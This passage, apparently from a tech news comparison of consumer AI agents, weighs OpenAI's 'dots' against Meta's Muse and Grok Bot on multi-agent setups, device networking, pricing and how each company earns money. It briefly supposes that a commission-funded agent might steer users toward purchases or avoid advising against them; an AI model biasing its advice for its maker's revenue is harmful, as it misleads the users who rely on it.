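Grok Bot's main advantage over dots is that a person can have several agents, and so can separate home from work or follow two large projects without mixing up the conversations. OpenAI defended having a single dot by arguing that Astra is a strong enough generalist to make specialised agents unnecessary. Voorhees points out that even a perfect generalist would put everything in the same thread. He suspected that OpenAI was really worried about running out of server capacity, and Altman's remark that dots use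 a lot of computing power supports him.

Muse handles multiple computers better. It can join a user's private network through Tailscale, a service that links a person's devices securely over the internet, and Voorhees thought this would solve his problem with the three Macs. Few people have that problem, and for most users a bigger difference is that Muse has a feed of reminders and a page of suggested tasks, which Radochia found useful for working out what to ask for next.

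Meta and OpenAI also make money from their agents in different ways. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a share of transactions, so the company would earn more when Muse's users buy more. Radochia has already spent a few dollars on eBay because of Muse's recommendations, and he wasn't sure that was a good thing. There is no sign that Muse recommended anything unsuitable, but a user might reasonably wonder whether it would advise against a purchase that earned Meta a commission.

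OpenAI's subscriptions give it less reason to encourage spending, though the contrast is less clear than it was in September. US subscribers can now have a dot check out for them through ChatGPT Wallet if they approve each purchase. TechRadar reports that in the UK, OpenAI has partnered with retailers including Tesco, John Lewis and Marks & Spencer, and with the price-comparison site MoneySuperMarket. If OpenAI earns a commission from any of these companies, its subscribers will have the same reason for doubt as Muse's users.

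Existing habits probably matter more than any single feature when choosing between the two. At launch, Shipper thought that people who already relied on Grok Bot, Muse or Instinct shouldn't switch unless they also used ChatGPT or Codex heavily. Keverenge gave similar advice in December, after the lowest price had fallen by 80%. Muse can watch eBay listings and flag missed emails for free, so a dot makes more sense for people who already do much of their work in ChatGPT and don't want to explain it again to another app.
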